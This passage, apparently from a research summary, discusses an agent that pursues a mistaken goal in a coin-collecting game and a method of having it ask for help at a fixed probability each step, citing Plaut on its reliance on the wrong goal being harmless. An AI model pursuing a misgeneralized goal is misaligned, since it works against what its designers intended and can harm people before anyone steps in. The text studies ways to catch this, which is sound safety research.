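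One of the two best methods was to ask for help with a fixed probability at every step. This works because levels last longer when the agent misses the coin. With a probability of 1% per step, the agent asks for help in about 39% of levels that last 50 steps and in more than 99% of those that last 500. As Plaut notes, the method depends on the agent's mistaken goal being harmless, as it is when the agent just waits at the wall. If the goal caused harm from the first step, the request for help could come too late.
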